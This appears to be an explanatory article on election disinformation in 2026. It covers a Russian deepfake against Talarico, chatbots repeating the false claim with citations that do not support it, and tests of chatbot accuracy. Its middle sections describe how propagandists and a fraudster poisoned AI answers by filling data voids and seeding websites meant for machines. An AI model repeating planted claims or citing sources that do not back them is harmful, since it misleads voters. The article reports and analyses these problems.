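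The operators seem to have needed few fake accounts. *Russian Propaganda Operation Hits Talarico with Fake Sex Abuse Video* (Sellers, 2026) reports that about 15 marketing bots reposted the accusation before larger political accounts picked it up, including one with more than 185,000 followers. The videos had over 850,000 views within 24 hours, according to an estimate cited in YAC News' *Russian operation's deepfake accused Talarico of assaulting a pupil* (2026). Fewer Texas voters than that must have seen them, since some people watched more than once and others lived elsewhere.

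Specialists exposed the fake within about a day. By the end of October 21, Lead Stories and NewsGuard had debunked it, and Graphika, a company that tracks influence operations, had attributed it with high confidence to the Russian operation Storm-1516. X removed the original posts and suspended the accounts behind them. But MPR News' *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026) reports that copies were still online a week later, some with hundreds of shares.

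Storm-1516 had told almost the same story in a 2024 video about Tim Walz, then the Democratic candidate for vice president. That video also used a former student's stolen identity, and it reportedly reached millions of people. According to the AI Incident Database, later analysis found that it relied on an impersonator, not AI. This kind of fake therefore doesn't require AI, though AI saves the operators from having to find an actor.

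The Talarico video was one of several fakes in the campaign. A week earlier, Lead Stories had debunked a fabricated image supposedly from a surveillance camera at his house. MPR News describes another video, probably from the same Russian network, that used the name of a former intern to attack Sherrod Brown, the Democratic Senate candidate in Ohio. Each new fake needs its own debunking, and people who look for one in the first few hours may not find it.

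### What the AI tools told people

The morning after the Talarico video appeared, NewsGuard asked several AI tools about the accusation. Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the falsehood, as did AI Overview, the summary Google places above its search results. Jessica Brandt describes the test in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* (2026) and adds that the sources AI Overview cited did not mention the matter. The citations would have reassured readers who didn't open them, although anyone who did could have noticed the problem.

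Brandt argues that a false claim carries more authority as a chatbot's answer than as a social media post. She thinks AI companies should make their chatbots warn users when information is scarce or comes from weak sources. In this case, a useful answer would have been that an unverified video was circulating.

In September, Google and Microsoft had announced safeguards for the midterms. Neither responded to NewsGuard's questions about the Talarico answers, so it is unclear whether they changed anything afterward.

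### How false claims get into chatbots' answers

A false claim can reach a chatbot's answer in two main ways. Many chatbots search the web when someone asks a question, then summarize what they find. Companies also train their models on huge collections of web pages, so a claim that appears on many pages may influence a model even when it doesn't search. The Talarico accusation almost certainly reached the chatbots through search, because it was only a day old when they repeated it, and collecting data and training a model take much longer.

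Searching works badly when reliable sources have not yet covered a subject, a gap researchers call a data void. People who invent a story can start filling the void before anyone else knows about the story. Brandt thinks Storm-1516 may have benefited from this without deliberately targeting chatbots.

Other people do seem to have targeted AI answers. According to the FBI, an Oregon man used "poisoned" AI Overviews to convince women that he was a professional football player. *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women* (Dupré, 2026) reports that he and a partner allegedly took $1.3 million from dozens of victims. Looking him up would have made the lie more convincing. False claims about an obscure person are probably easy to plant, because few accurate pages compete with the false ones.

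Propagandists could try the same thing on a much larger scale by filling hundreds of websites with text meant mainly for machines. In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that a pro-Kremlin network called Pravda had "infected" AI tools around the world. Its audit found that the ten leading tools repeated false claims from the network. The audit shows that the tools could fail when asked about those claims, but "infected" suggests a broader problem. A model can repeat a false story about one obscure event without having a general pro-Russian slant.

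In a later test, six popular chatbots debunked such stories about three-quarters of the time. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), journalists and NewsGuard researchers chose 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. They wrote two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. For example, they asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled.

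The chatbots also failed less often than ordinary search engines, even though a search counted as a failure only if every relevant link on the first page repeated the false story. AI summaries did worse than ordinary search results but debunked the stories more often than not. Google's summaries were right most of the time, while Microsoft Bing's usually failed to debunk the story.

The test may make chatbots look more reliable than they are with breaking news. The 15 stories first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026, and NPR and NewsGuard asked about them in mid-July, so many were weeks or months old. NewsGuard had also fact-checked all of them. When AI tools repeated the Talarico accusation, the first debunkings were only just appearing, so the tools had much less information to draw on.

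Other evidence also points to data voids as a large part of the problem. Morgan Wack, a researcher quoted by NPR, found that AI tools make more mistakes when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. In the NPR test, AI answers cited state-controlled and state-aligned media about as often as search results linked to them. If propagandists had special influence over AI tools, we would expect those sites to appear much more often in AI answers than in search results.

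The problem may be worse in languages where a government controls most of what people can publish. NPR describes a study in *Nature* in which models gave more favorable answers about China's government when asked in Chinese than in English. NPR's own test used only English.

### How many voters asked, and what they learned

In a May 2026 poll of 1,892 registered voters described in *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026), only 15 percent said they planned to get political information from a chatbot. Many more people see AI answers without looking for them. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) cites a Pew survey in which 60 percent of American adults said they read the AI summaries above search results. In the NPR test, these summaries were less reliable than chatbots, but they probably reach more people.

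In *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, published the day before the election, McQue (2026) reported that millions of Americans were turning to AI for election information, and that chatbots were getting facts about voting wrong and recommending candidates.

Estimates of how often chatbots get facts wrong vary widely. States United tested ChatGPT and Google's AI on common questions about registration, voting and candidates. The company Forum AI asked four chatbots harder questions about the news, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). NewsGuard regularly tests whether chatbots repeat false claims, and The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026) reports some of the results.

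| Test | Questions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, August 2025 | News | False claims in 35% of answers |
| States United, fall 2025 | Voting and candidates | Errors in 8.2% of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9% of Google's |
| States United, early 2026 | Voting and candidates | No errors |
| Forum AI, published May 2026 | Elections | Errors in nearly 36% of answers |
| NPR and NewsGuard, July 2026 | False stories spread by foreign states | About a quarter of chatbot answers did not fully debunk the story |

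The type of question probably explains much of the variation. A registration deadline has one official answer, which a chatbot can find on a government website, but a disputed news event may have no such source.

Chatbots have become better at routine questions about voting. In a test that PBS reported in early 2024, Gemini got nearly two-thirds of its answers about voting wrong. Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that a year earlier he would have recommended an internet search over AI, but that the tools were becoming more accurate. He pointed out that few voters would otherwise spend hours researching their options at the county clerk's office.

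The perfect score in early 2026 is less impressive than it looks. Partway through the test, Google began answering many election questions with only a list of links, which made no claims that could be false. ChatGPT still wrote full answers, but 88.9 percent of its answers about who was running for governor left out at least one declared candidate, so a voter could overlook a candidate without reading anything false.

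### When everyone checks the same source

Asking a second AI tool helps only if the two tools tend to make different mistakes. Suppose a voter thinks an accusation has a 10 percent chance of being true. An AI tool confirms 90 percent of true accusations and 20 percent of false ones, so its confirmation should raise the voter's estimate to 33 percent. If a second, equally accurate tool makes its mistakes independently and also confirms the accusation, the estimate should rise to 69 percent. But if the second tool reads the same web pages and always gives the same answer as the first, the estimate should stay at 33 percent. In that case, a voter who treats the two answers as independent will be about twice as confident as the evidence justifies.

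On October 21, Gemini, Copilot and AI Overview all made the same mistake about Talarico. A careful voter who consulted all three could have been more misled than one who consulted none.

The same thing can happen to a whole electorate. If a thousand people each ask the same tool about an accusation, they can truthfully tell their friends that they looked it up. Their friends will seem to have a thousand separate checks, when there was only one.

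Errors would be less widely shared if the tools gave different people different answers. Hsu's *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* describes an MIT research project on this variation. If the differences are random and most answers are right, people who compare answers can catch the mistakes. If a chatbot instead tells people what fits their politics, each side will find its own errors confirmed. The MIT researchers said it was too early to draw firm conclusions about bias or accuracy.

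A shared source can also spread a correction quickly. Once a good fact-check is online, every tool that finds it can give the right answer to everyone who asks. Wack and other researchers found that including fact-checks in training data may also greatly improve models' answers. After NPR told Microsoft about the failed questions, Bing stopped showing AI summaries for them, and Google said it had updated some of its answers.

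But these repairs don't reach people who have already asked, and early voting makes even a one-day delay matter. A Texan who asked Gemini about Talarico on the morning of October 21 and voted that afternoon would have had no reason to ask again, and could not have changed the vote anyway.

Lead Stories settled the question by phoning the man whose name was on the account, a check that did not depend on AI or on what was already online. Most voters can't do that, so they depend on someone else to do it and publish the result. If there are fewer journalists and fact-checkers, data voids will last longer.

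### Campaigns that text with AI

Some voters in 2026 also heard from chatbots that worked openly for one side. CBS News reports that a growing number of campaigns used AI to text with voters. The campaigns gave the AI approved material and instructions, and used it to record what voters cared about and sometimes to try to change their minds. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, used it even though he described himself as "personally pretty against AI." He said that using it was probably the most complicated decision of his campaign, but he hoped the conversations would make people feel that someone was listening.

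These conversations are harder to check than a viral video. Fact-checkers found the Talarico fake because it was public, but a false statement in a text message may reach only one voter. Bayar (2026), in *Political Campaigns Are Using Generative AI for Conversations with Voters*, warns that voters could also receive promises that the campaign doesn't endorse. Thousands of voters could each receive a slightly different promise, and none of them would know unless they compared messages. But a voter can show a written message to a journalist, while a doorstep conversation with a canvasser leaves no such record.

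### The effect on the election

The video's view count shows how far it spread, but not how many people believed it or voted differently because of it. The result of the Texas race doesn't show that either. If a tenth of the 850,000 views each came from a different Texas voter, and the video changed the votes of 1 in 100 of them, that would be 850 votes, too few to detect among the millions in a statewide election. The number could also be zero, since people who share an accusation like this often already oppose the candidate.

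Researchers could learn more by surveying similar voters who did and did not see the video, or who received different answers when they asked about it. Even a careful survey could miss a small effect. There is also reason for caution about large effects, since researchers found no meaningful link between exposure to Russia's much longer Twitter campaign in 2016 and changes in people's attitudes or voting behavior. But chatbots could not repeat claims from that campaign at the time, so the finding is weak evidence of what happens when the tools people use to check a story repeat it too.
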